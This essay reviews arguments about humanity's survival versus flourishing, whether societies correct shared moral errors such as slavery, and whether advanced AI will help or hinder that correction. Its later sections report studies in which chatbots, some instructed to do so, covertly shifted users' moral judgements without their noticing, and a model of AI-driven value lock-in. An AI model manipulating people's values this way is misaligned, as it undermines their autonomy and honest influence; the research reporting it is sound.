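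Suppose that every future in which humanity survives is happy and worth 0.1. Now suppose instead that half of these futures are splendid and worth 0.5, while the other half contain only miserable digital minds and are worth −0.3. The average is 0.1 in both cases, so with *S* at 0.8 the ratio is 36 in both. But nobody suffers from the shortfall in the first case, while in the second there is an even chance, if humanity survives, of a catastrophe worse than extinction. Most people who fear shared moral error have something like the second case in mind, but the ratio doesn't distinguish it from the first.

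Negative futures can also change the sign of the result. Forethought assumes that *F* is positive, meaning that survival is worth having. MacAskill, in draft work he mentions in *Better Futures*, estimates that suffering deserves perhaps four to ten times as much weight as happiness. If a weight of four turned the −0.3 in the example into −1.2, the average would be −0.35. Raising *S* would then make the expected future worse, so a ratio of two gains would no longer make sense.

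Moorhouse says that the essays leave out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because he or MacAskill thinks them unimportant or very unlikely. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argued that promoting Flourishing is safer, since survival could mean spreading wild animal suffering or creating digital minds that suffer. MacAskill agreed with the main point but doubted that wild animals would matter much in the long run. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so digital minds could vastly outnumber wild animals. Another commenter replied that it is hard to find any action that reliably makes the future better, and that preventing extinction often looks like one of the most reliable.

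Someone who thinks that killing eight billion people is much worse than failing to create trillions of happy ones can accept all of MacAskill's arithmetic and still give priority to preventing extinction.

### Gains that people could actually make

The figures of 72% and 2% are the gains from solving each problem completely, which nobody knows how to do. The ratio between the gains stays the same if the same fraction of each problem is solved. For example, removing 1% of the shortfall in *F* would gain 0.72% of the best feasible future's value, and removing 1% of the risk to survival would gain 0.02%.

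Raising *F* by one percentage point gains 0.8%, while raising *S* by one percentage point gains 0.1%, so the ratio falls from 36 to 8 when the comparison uses percentage points. Forethought prefers the proportional measure, which gives ratios between 1.9 and 9,801 for the range of *S* and *F* that it considers reasonable. Its own estimate is around 100. But if removing 1% of the shortfall took more than 36 times as much work as removing 1% of the risk, reducing the risk would be the better use of effort even on MacAskill's numbers.

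Forethought thinks that simple multiplication may exaggerate the value of preventing a catastrophe, because the worlds that need saving may be badly run in other ways. It imagines two equally likely worlds, a well-run one where *F* is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%, and a badly run one where *F* is 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, but someone who prevents a catastrophe is 95% likely to be in the badly run world, so the expected value of the future they save is only 1.9% of the best future's. Making survival certain would then gain about 0.4% instead of 2%, and the ratio would rise from 36 to about 185.

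A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* doubted that danger and bad government go together like this. Competition between countries, companies and scientists makes AI more dangerous, but it has also driven much of human progress. A single all-powerful state might be safer but worse to live in. MacAskill answered that competition's past success is a poor guide to a world with AGI. If the risks in Forethought's example were swapped, making the better world the more dangerous one, the ratio would be about 20. The correlation can therefore change the ratio by a factor of nine in this example, but it does not reverse the ranking.

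Another objection is that aiming at the best feasible future is unwise if humanity will almost certainly miss it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the attempt to sailing for a small island. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that the island is small, but would rather improve the ship, by strengthening institutions and moral judgement so that society keeps improving. This is a good reason not to aim at anyone's picture of a perfect society, and MacAskill also warns against doing that. The objection matters less for the arithmetic, because a rise in *F* from 10% to 20% counts for as much as a rise from 90% to 100%.

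The choice between the two problems may also be less stark than the formula implies. In a forum comment on a similar debate about extinction and other risks, jackva argued that few actions predictably help with one and not the other. A treaty to delay superintelligence, as MIRI proposes, could help with both. If it raised *S* from 0.8 to 0.85 and *F* from 0.10 to 0.11, the expected value of the future would rise from 8% to about 9.4% of that of the best possible future, whichever problem the treaty's supporters had meant to solve.

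## Whether societies correct their moral errors

On MacAskill's numbers, shared moral error looks like the largest problem only if people stay mistaken. If societies usually discover their moral errors and correct them, much of the shortfall in Flourishing might disappear without any special effort. History gives some grounds for hope, because people have corrected errors that most societies once accepted, such as slavery, the torture of suspects and the legal subjection of women. Slavery is now illegal in every country. Williams, though, takes this history as a sign that present societies have terrible errors of their own.

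### The argument from moral progress

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that values have moved towards liberalism for centuries, on many issues and in nearly every country. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes needless coercion and violence. Aristotle, for example, described the just capture of slaves as a kind of hunting, and interrogators once tortured suspected witches until they confessed and named others, whom they could then torture too. In Europe, the yearly murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 in recent times. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were by the time Huemer wrote.

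Huemer thinks this pattern needs a single explanation. A historian can say why Abraham Lincoln freed slaves during a civil war, but explaining every reform in every country separately would require a great many coincidences. He proposes that liberal values are correct and that people have some ability, however weak, to recognise moral truths. In any society a few people are less biased than the rest and notice some of its errors, though they rarely see far beyond their own culture. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders, so they move society slightly closer to the truth. The next generation starts from these improved views and can notice further errors.

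If Huemer is right, a society that mistreats digital minds will probably realise it one day, but the process he describes is slow. If each 25-year generation closed a fifth of the remaining gap between its society's values and the correct ones, about half the original gap would remain after 75 years (0.8³) and about a tenth after 250 years (0.8¹⁰). A society's view of digital minds could improve steadily while it went on mistreating them for two centuries.

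Huemer also applies a two-step argument to slavery. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is seriously unjust, so people would probably come to see it as unjust. People tend to abolish practices they see as seriously unjust, so they would probably abolish slavery. The history of British abolition suggests that the second step is at least as doubtful as the first, though it may look safer.

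### How Britain abolished slavery

For most of history, free people who objected to slavery objected to particular cases or effects of it rather than to slavery itself. Christopher Leslie Brown, a Columbia University historian of British abolitionism, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that in the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave the Native Americans it had conquered. No movement against all slavery followed. According to the Acton Institute, the main Christian criticism before the 1780s concerned slavery's spiritual effects. For example, critics accused slaveholders of tolerating fornication because slaves could not formally marry.

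Enslaved people resisted throughout, by escaping and rebelling, and a few free dissenters condemned slavery altogether. One was Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who saw slavery in Barbados in the 1720s. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) describes how Lay staged theatrical protests to shame slaveholders and people mocked him for it.

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown stresses the wide gap between holding a moral view and acting on it. Many eighteenth-century people were horrified when they learned about the slave trade but did nothing, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. He compares them with people today who, in his view, know that eating animals is cruel but do it because it is customary.

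In Brown's account, the American Revolution made slavery a political issue. American patriots blamed British merchants for it and the British blamed American planters, so both sides had publicly admitted that someone deserved blame. After Britain lost the war, several groups found that opposing the slave trade also served their other goals. Wyman-McCarthy mentions Evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable and Quakers who wanted to strengthen their identity as a denomination. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important English campaigner, hoped to make a name for himself. Brown does not think these other goals made any of them insincere.

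A society that has recognised a moral error can still spend decades on remedies that do not work. In 1787, campaigners founded a group to abolish the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, 46 years after the group was founded and more than a century after Lay was in Barbados. The campaigners had expected slavery to decline once the trade ended. When it did not, they tried a register of slaves, then rules for milder treatment, then gradual emancipation, before they demanded immediate freedom.

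Abolition was delayed despite public support. Brown told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions, which required almost no sacrifice from them because the slaves were overseas. But slaveholders had powerful friends in Parliament, and many wealthy people who disliked slavery were also nervous about confiscating property. Both victories came after political changes that had little to do with slavery. William Pitt's death in 1806 led to a short-lived government that included several opponents of the trade. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more people the vote, and the new Parliament was more willing to listen to abolitionists, though it still paid slaveholders for the people they had to free.

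### Whether abolition was likely

In the same interview, Brown called the changes that ended slavery "very unlikely" given what the eighteenth-century world was like. MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* draws on Brown's research and suggests that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. The two men mean slightly different things by contingency. Wyman-McCarthy explains that Brown stresses the unusual circumstances after the American Revolutionary War, while MacAskill stresses activists' choices. *Reclaiming Moral Capital* also quotes a more cautious statement from MacAskill, that abolition was "at least arguably" contingent to a significant degree.

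The best-known case for the opposite view is economic. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Research in the 1970s undermined the claim about profits by showing that Atlantic slavery remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. He also doubts that machines would have made it obsolete, because people have used slaves as soldiers, servants, officials and sexual victims as well as farm workers. But he thinks historians need to re-examine how slavery and industrialisation were connected.

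A better argument that abolition was likely rests on the movement's persistence. Once abolitionists had organised, they could survive decades of defeat and wait for a friendly government. Brown accepts this. He thinks it was unlikely that a movement would arise at all, but that once one had, some legal attack on slavery became far more likely. He sounds more moderate still in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, where he says he is not calling abolition unlikely, only denying that it was inevitable or a natural part of modernisation. He adds that if Clarkson had died of smallpox as a child, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one.

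Much of the disagreement disappears once the probability that a movement starts is separated from the probability that it then succeeds. Suppose a movement has a 5% chance of starting in any 25-year generation, and then a 20% chance of winning in any decade. On average, it would take 500 years to start but only another 50 to win. A movement would almost certainly win eventually, yet there would be a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none even started in the next 250 years. Someone who says that slavery was bound to end eventually and someone who says that it could easily have lasted into the present may therefore both be right, though the date matters a great deal to slavery's victims.

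Brown's history also weakens Huemer's argument from coincidence. Huemer asks why every country abolished slavery if there was no general tendency towards moral truth. Brown attributes the spread of abolition to Britain, which was the world's most powerful state after 1815 and used diplomacy and its navy to press other countries to follow it. He says no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force.

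Haiti fits that claim poorly. Enslaved people there began their revolution in 1791, sixteen years before Britain banned even the slave trade. Bunk, an American history website, presents the view that this revolution led to abolition. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticizes MacAskill for crediting moral change with ending slavery and neglecting revolution, war and payments to slaveowners. If force and money were major causes of abolition, some societies stopped a wrong without first being persuaded that it was wrong. That gives less reason for hope when victims cannot fight and nobody will pay their owners to free them.

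Huemer treats reforms on many issues as separate signs of the same tendency, but some of these reforms caused others. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the campaign for women's rights grew directly out of the campaign against slavery. He also thinks revulsion at the whipping of slaves helped turn people against whipping in the Royal Navy. If one unlikely movement set off several others, together they are weaker evidence of a general tendency than the same number of independent movements would be. But they do suggest that correcting one error can make it easier to correct others.

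### What surveys show about changing values

Some people expect moral errors to fade as countries grow richer and better educated. Their main evidence is the World Values Survey, which has surveyed representative samples in many countries since 1981. As countries develop, their people tend to care less about security and survival and more about self-expression, which includes tolerance and personal freedom. When Wiblin put this argument to Brown on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Brown said he gave it no weight. He pointed out that the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, as was ancient Rome.

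Countries also grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds of the survey. The comparison covers 76 countries that took part at least twice between 1981 and 2022, with 406,185 respondents in total. The spread between countries, measured as the standard deviation of their average answers, rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia, and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Most of the growth in spread came from a widening gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike.

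Moral views in two countries can diverge even when they change in the same direction. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap widened by half. Views can also move in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while the share of Pakistanis who did so rose from 32% to 49%.

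These figures are consistent with Huemer's view, because he expects convergence to take centuries. The spread grew mostly in the earlier survey rounds and then levelled off, and a new round covers 2024 to 2026. The answers that diverged most concern sex, family life and death, not slavery or torture. But the figures are evidence against the idea that nearly every society is now moving in the same direction, and against the hope that wealth alone will make them do so.

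Divergence in values between countries offers some protection against shared moral error, because people in one country may notice what everyone in another has missed. In the survey data, countries whose citizens agree most with one another tend to differ most from the rest of the world, so a society with few critics at home is likely to have some abroad. If the whole world came to share one set of values, those outside critics would disappear, which would be a loss unless the values happened to be right.

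### Why past corrections may be a poor guide

People who judge the past by their own values will nearly always find progress. Even values that had drifted at random would give this impression. A walker who takes every step in a random direction will usually end up farther from the places she passed long ago than from those she passed recently, so when she looks back, her wandering will look like a journey towards the spot where she now stands.

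Huemer replies that the drift was not random, because the reforms all fit one coherent outlook and go against biases that evolution and group loyalty would lead us to expect. This is a better argument than insisting that present values are correct, but a trend can be long and coherent without being moral progress. A character in the Slate Star Codex dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) points out that the West began colonising on a large scale around 1450 and continued for five hundred years. Someone reasoning as Huemer does in 1750 could have concluded that history tends towards empire. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that values have shifted in a liberal direction but argues that the shift is easier to explain if there are no objective moral truths for people to discover. In that case, the trend would last only as long as the social causes that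 produced it.

The list of corrected errors is also misleading because it leaves out every error that nobody has noticed. Suppose a society makes twenty serious moral errors, notices only five, and corrects those. Its historians will write about five errors, all corrected, and conclude that the society is very good at correcting its mistakes, just as they would if it had made only those five.

Victims who demanded their rights, as enslaved people and women did, also contributed to many of the known corrections. Attacks on slavery by formerly enslaved writers such as Olaudah Equiano were hard to reconcile with the claim that slaves were content or incapable of anything better. British abolition shows that other people can act on victims' behalf, but also that they may overlook what the victims want and keep related moral errors. Brown says that none of the leading abolitionists really asked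 enslaved people what they wanted. Nearly all of them expected freed slaves to go on working much as before, and most Europeans who opposed slavery still believed in racial inferiority.

Animals can struggle and cry out, but they cannot write a memoir or organise a petition. Their advocates depend on showing people what happens to them, as abolitionists did with a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, which showed 454 people packed into its hold. Digital minds might speak fluently, but their words would be weaker evidence than Equiano's. Their owners might design them to approve of their treatment, and critics could suspect that any system that says it is suffering learned to say so from human writing.

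Some wrongs have grown while others have shrunk. When Parliament abolished slavery, the world had about a billion people and no factory farms. According to figures from Jotautaitė and colleagues, people now slaughter about nine farmed animals a year for every person alive, and even more farmed fish. If this is a serious wrong, humanity may be doing more wrong in total than it was two centuries ago, despite all the reforms on Huemer's list. Huemer defines liberalism in terms of the equality and dignity of persons, so a society could become more liberal in his sense while treating animals worse.

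Pride in correcting one moral error can even help a society to overlook or justify another. Brown told 80,000 Hours that Western Europeans came to see themselves as the people who had abolished slavery, and then used the fight against slavery in Africa as an excuse to colonise the continent. He still regards the legal abolition of slavery everywhere as real progress.

### Social moral epistemology

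The philosopher Allen Buchanan uses the term "social moral epistemology" for the study of how institutions and social practices affect people's chances of holding true moral beliefs. He thinks some institutions and practices reduce the risk of systematic moral error. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, apply the idea to AI. They want designers to look beyond their own moral beliefs, using methods such as citizen consultation and analysis of who will be affected. They also ask what designers should do if society as a whole is in error, and whether it can uncover its blind spots before it builds them into AI systems. They refer readers to Buchanan's work for answers.

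Consultation alone would not have exposed the evils of the slave trade. According to Wyman-McCarthy, most Britons in the early eighteenth century who thought about the trade at all would have considered it a fact about the world that could not be changed. The people it affected most were on ships and plantations thousands of miles away, and nobody would have invited them to a consultation, because organisers invite only those they already think of including. The same limitation applies to seats in a moral parliament.

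The history of abolition suggests some conditions that help more. Brown attributes the Quakers' early role partly to their lack of a fixed theology. They had fewer gatekeepers than other churches, so a minority who thought slavery un-Quaker could eventually change the whole group's position. Britons could also condemn slavery more easily because few people in Britain owned slaves or personally depended on slavery, and because many believed that English law did not recognise it. That belief came from the Somerset case of 1772, in which a court ruled that slaveholders could not force slaves to leave England. The British elite had all found it convenient not to discuss slavery, until they quarrelled among themselves over America.

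Nobody planned these conditions to improve British morals, but a society could create similar ones deliberately. It could protect dissenters inside AI companies and farming businesses, and let outsiders with no money at stake inspect the places where harm might be happening. Modern meat-eaters mostly see a product in a shop, just as Britons saw sugar, and people in an office that rents digital workers would see only the finished work. Slave traders on the African coast saw the harm directly and carried on, so inspection does not guarantee that people will recognise what they see as wrong.

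Gabriel and Ghazavi add that designers should ask moral questions early, including whether to build a technology at all, because their options narrow as a project goes on. They repeat a well-known account in which low bridges built by Robert Moses, the New York planner, made it hard to run public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to wealthier areas. Even if voters turn against segregation within a generation, the bridges stay low until someone pays to rebuild them.

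## Whether advanced AI helps or hinders moral correction

Parliament abolished slavery more than a century after Benjamin Lay saw it in Barbados. Advanced AI might shorten such delays by finding moral errors sooner and explaining them better than any campaigner could. It might also lengthen them by giving everyone an adviser that repeats what their society already believes. If AI mostly helps, people could correct shared moral errors soon after they learn to control AI, but if it mostly hinders, their control of AI makes those errors harder to correct.

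### The hopeful case

AI should be good at correcting factual mistakes, which would help when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. It should also be good at exposing faulty reasoning that people would admit to once they saw it. For example, it might show a farmer that all his reasons for protecting dogs apply equally to pigs.

AI could also find arguments that nobody has thought of. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill think AI will very likely become better at ethical reasoning than any human. They quote Nick Bostrom's suggestion that the best human philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it. With such AI, each person could run billions of simulations of what they would believe after reflecting for millions of years, from different starting points and by different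 methods.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think very few possible futures are great, but people can reach a rare outcome if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

Wealth might help too. Most people tire of extra luxuries, so someone with even a weak wish to do good might spend nearly all of a large enough fortune on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this argument partly persuasive, but point out that today's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what they would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit, such as the desire to own more galaxies than a rival.

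Patience could favour altruists as well, because people who care about distant generations save more. If two fortunes start equal, one that grows at 5% a year will be about seven times as large after a century as one that grows at 3%. But patient people can still hold mistaken moral views, and the most important decisions may come before their savings have had time to grow.

In 2022, MacAskill's estimate of Flourishing was below 1%. The hopeful arguments raised it closer to 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

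### Why reflection may not bring agreement

An adviser can correct only the beliefs its user lets it question. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare future users of AI to politicians, who choose advisers with a similar outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. A company that owns digital minds could ask its AI how to treat them efficiently and never ask whether it should own them. A more intelligent adviser would not help, and might make matters worse, because if it took the company's premises for granted, it could defend them better than the company could.

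People who do ask the deeper question may not want to act on the answer. Someone buying his partner a birthday present might suspect that, after ages of ethical reflection, he would give the money to strangers instead, but he will probably still buy the present. The AI could try to explain the argument, but he may not be persuaded in an afternoon by an argument that would take him a million years of reflection to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this difficulty by imagining an attempt to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

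People sometimes follow advice they cannot understand. A patient takes a drug without knowing how it works because he wants to get well and trusts his doctor. People could follow moral advice in the same way if they wanted to do what is right, whatever it turned out to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many people want this. They think most people want more of the particular things they like, including their own power.

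Reflection could even increase disagreement. Two people who set off from the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart will be less than 2 metres apart after walking 10 metres, but about 28 kilometres apart after 160 kilometres. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a similar comparison to argue that people agree today partly because nobody has reflected very far. With AI, people could reflect much further, especially if they also use technology to alter their own minds. But the comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to find, more reflection could reduce disagreement.

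Some of today's moral agreement comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the American government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A community with its own AI workers and star system would have less need to please its neighbours, so it could keep its moral errors more easily.

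### The dilemma about moral truth

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that widespread agreement on a good future is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, AI might discover the correct morality and convince people of it. But that morality may be very different from what people want and seem weird or alien to most of them.

How people respond to an AI's moral conclusions depends on how moral beliefs affect motivation. Philosophers called internalists think that anyone who really believes an act is wrong has at least some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people may choose not to hear the AI's conclusions, much as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Externalists think that someone can believe an act is wrong and not care at all. If they are right, a whole society could learn the truth and ignore it. People can easily live with a gap between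 belief and action, as did the many Britons who were horrified by the slave trade and did nothing.

If moral realism is false, the gap between morality and motivation shrinks, because each person's standard is their own considered view. But different people then have little reason to reach the same conclusions. They start with different intuitions, and they may also disagree about how to reflect, such as how far to trust a simple theory that conflicts with a strong intuition.

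Moorhouse and MacAskill think that two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted the greatest total happiness, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it, and what kind of brain or computer produces it most efficiently. If they had an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, they would agree on all ten only about 11% of the time.

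This is a good reason to doubt that everyone will settle on the same ideal future, but a much weaker reason to think that AI cannot correct the worst shared errors. People who disagree about all ten questions can still agree that nobody should keep billions of minds in misery, just as people with very different religions agree in condemning slavery. How much AI-assisted reflection could help therefore depends on which loss matters most. It might prevent a great deal of suffering without achieving most of the value in MacAskill's model.

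### Moral trade and threats

People who never agree may still be able to make a moral trade, a deal they make because it improves the world by their own moral standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. If he agrees to recycle and she agrees to stop littering, both think the world is better.

The gains could be enormous in a future with the resources of space. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority use all the other reachable galaxies. Because the majority has little use for distant galaxies, each side would get a nearly ideal future by its own standards, even though the minority started with little power.

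Trade could also protect victims whom most people do not care about. Suppose that treating digital minds decently would cost their owners 0.5% of the world's income, and that people who care about the minds have 1% of it. Those people could pay the full cost and keep half their income, and the owners would not have to change their moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make such deals easier, by searching for them with little effort and by making contracts that nobody can break.

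People can bargain over a moral error only if someone recognizes it. For example, no one will offer to pay for better treatment of digital minds unless someone suspects that they suffer. Perhaps few people need to recognize the error. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider cases in which at least roughly one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today, holds the correct view and wants to act on it.

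Bargains are also harder to find when both sides want the same resources for different purposes. If two religions each want to fill every galaxy with worshippers of their own god, each loses something it values highly when it gives up a galaxy. Sometimes one outcome can satisfy both sides. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. But if each side's ideal is very specific, a compromise may be worth little to either.

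The willingness to pay for moral improvements also creates a danger. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention paying someone to set a caged bird free. A seller who can count on such customers has a reason to catch more birds. Someone who knows that Bob cares about animals could also threaten to mistreat them unless he hands over money. If Bob refuses and the person carries out the threat, he gets the outcome he was trying to prevent. If he pays, he has less money for everything else he thinks is good.

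Even rare threats could do great damage if suffering counts for more than happiness. If it counts ten times as much, the top of MacAskill's range, using one-eleventh of all resources to carry out threats would cancel the good done with the rest. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that threats may be hard to prevent and could leave the future "worse than nothing". People with good values might fare worst, since they may be less willing to make threats themselves.

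Relying on trade to make up for shared moral error requires protection against malice, because threats are a form of malice. It also requires preventing extreme concentrations of power, because after a successful coup there may be nobody with the correct moral view left to bargain with. Democracy does not guarantee trade either, since a majority could ban something that only a minority values. The alternative to bargaining is force, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with the correct moral view would be more likely to win a fight.

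### What current models do about animals

Whether AI will challenge shared moral errors or repeat them is partly an empirical question, and the best-studied case is the treatment of animals. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models act as travel agents. The models were Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three DeepSeek models and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. In one of the 13 scenarios, a customer asked for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville and did not mention animals. Two of the seven options involved fighting bulls, and the other five, such as a flamenco show, did not harm animals.

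An agent choosing at random would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 at 19%. The low scores do not prove that the models are indifferent to animals, because the researchers deliberately made a harmful option the closest match to each request. A conscientious human travel agent might also have booked a bullfight, but the researchers have not yet tested human travel agents.

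Results varied widely between scenarios. The models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to do better on activities whose public discussion focused more on animal welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match). The total amount of criticism was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.30 that could easily have been due to chance. With only 13 scenarios, even the stronger result is uncertain. If it holds, these models are more helpful where campaigners have already shifted public discussion than where hardly anyone has objected.

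Jotautaitė and colleagues found a similar divide in what models write. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models continued neutrally or approvingly 59% of the time on average when the animals were pigs, cows and chickens, but objected or refused 95% of the time when they were cats, dogs and dolphins.

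Seven models expressed less speciesist attitudes than American adults on a seven-point scale. The adults averaged about 3.6, while the models ranged from 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1 to 3.3 for Llama 4 Maverick. However, the scale is a published questionnaire, so the models may have learned from their training data which answers sound good. When the same models had to choose which of two sinking boats to rescue, they nearly always saved one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults showed. That choice may reflect a view about mental capacities rather than species.

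A company can change what these systems do with a few sentences. When Brazilek and colleagues told the AI travel agents that they worked for an ethical firm that cared about people, animals and places, every model avoided harmful options more often. The gains ranged from 17 percentage points for GPT-4.1 to 77 points. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided harmful options 94% of the time. This suggests that the models can take animals into account but usually don't unless asked, though they may just be good at following instructions. If a society shared a moral error, few companies would think to ask models to avoid it.

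### How far AI advice moves people

Several experiments from 2026 found that AI can change people's moral judgements. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers. Its 165 participants considered moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted generally accepted norms. An AI model that explained its answers influenced them about as much as a human majority did.

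*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared a control group with people who talked to a model that had either deontological or utilitarian principles. Its second study had about 270 participants. The deontological model raised its users' deontological leaning by 0.77 standard deviations relative to the control group. If scores followed a bell curve, about 78% of those users would score above the control group's average. The utilitarian model raised its users' utilitarian leaning by 0.67 standard deviations but left their deontological leaning almost unchanged.

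A chatbot's effects on people's moral judgements may last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements, and four with a chatbot that was not. The first chatbot shifted their judgements by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shift had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. The second had no effect. Participants found the two equally likeable and convincing and did not notice that one was trying to persuade them. However, their views about punishment did not change, and 53 people is a small sample for such large effects.

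This shows that people's moral judgements are not fixed, which may encourage readers who hope that AI will correct moral errors. But the chatbot could make people either stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, and the experiment on conformity moved people towards answers that most of society would call wrong. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that, after reading counterarguments from a model, 32% of participants reversed their judgement about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, and 37% reversed their judgement about whether to push someone off a footbridge to save the group. Changing one's mind after a good argument can show open-mindedness, but it doesn't show progress towards the truth if an equally fluent argument for the opposite view would have worked as well.

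These experiments also don't test whether AI advice makes people's moral views more alike. Human advisers can be just as persuasive, but each reaches few people, and they disagree with one another. If one model moves millions of people in the same direction, their views could become more uniform even if each conversation has only a modest effect.

### When models learn from people who learn from models

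That influence could reinforce itself. Developers train models on what people write and on which answers they prefer. The models pass those views on to users, who become more confident in them and express them in new text and ratings, from which the next model learns. Users may take a model's agreement as independent confirmation when it partly reflects their own opinion.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe this loop with a mathematical model. Every person makes their own imperfect measurements of some unknown quantity, and also learns from an AI that combines everyone's beliefs. If there are *N* − 1 people and one AI, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating someone else's belief as being as reliable as one's own. The outcome depends on the product

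(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above 1, the group is certain to settle on a false value and become very confident in it.

The reason is double counting. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product of the three numbers is 0.81, so each trip round the loop returns 81% of the weight old opinions had. After ten trips, only about 12% of the original weight is left, and new measurements can correct the mistake. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so after ten trips the old opinions count nearly seven times as much as they did at first, and new evidence cannot correct the mistake.

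With a hundred million users, the product would exceed 1 even if the weights were tiny. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group, so a popular model does not automatically meet the condition. Users might also notice the loop and allow for it, which the mathematical model rules out. Applying the mathematical model to ethics also requires assuming that people have some moral equivalent of a measurement, such as their reaction to seeing how a slave ship or a factory farm works. If they have none, nothing leads them towards the truth even without the AI.

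Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop using GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and an expert who secretly got its opinions from them. The simulated people debated four controversial topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. Over 200 rounds, opinions that started out spread across a scale from 0 to 1 gathered near 0.1 or 0.9. The simulated people received no new outside evidence, and real people may not behave like copies of a small language model.

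The best real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. The variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three points where the site switched to a newer version of a model, though the result for one of the three depended on the measure used.

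They then examined the heaviest 1% of users individually, to check whether the drops came only from a change in who was using the site. All six versions of this analysis linked model updates to less variety, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main one narrowly missed (*p* = 0.07). In one of the significant results, a standard measure of topic variety fell by 0.106 with each update, about a seventh of a standard deviation of the variation that the analysis left unexplained. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

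Even a definite drop in variety would not show that people were getting stuck in error. The study measured which concepts people mentioned, not what they believed about them, and two users who both ask about abortion may hold opposite views. Variety can also fall because people have learned something. If everyone stopped defending slavery, opinions about it would become less varied and more accurate.

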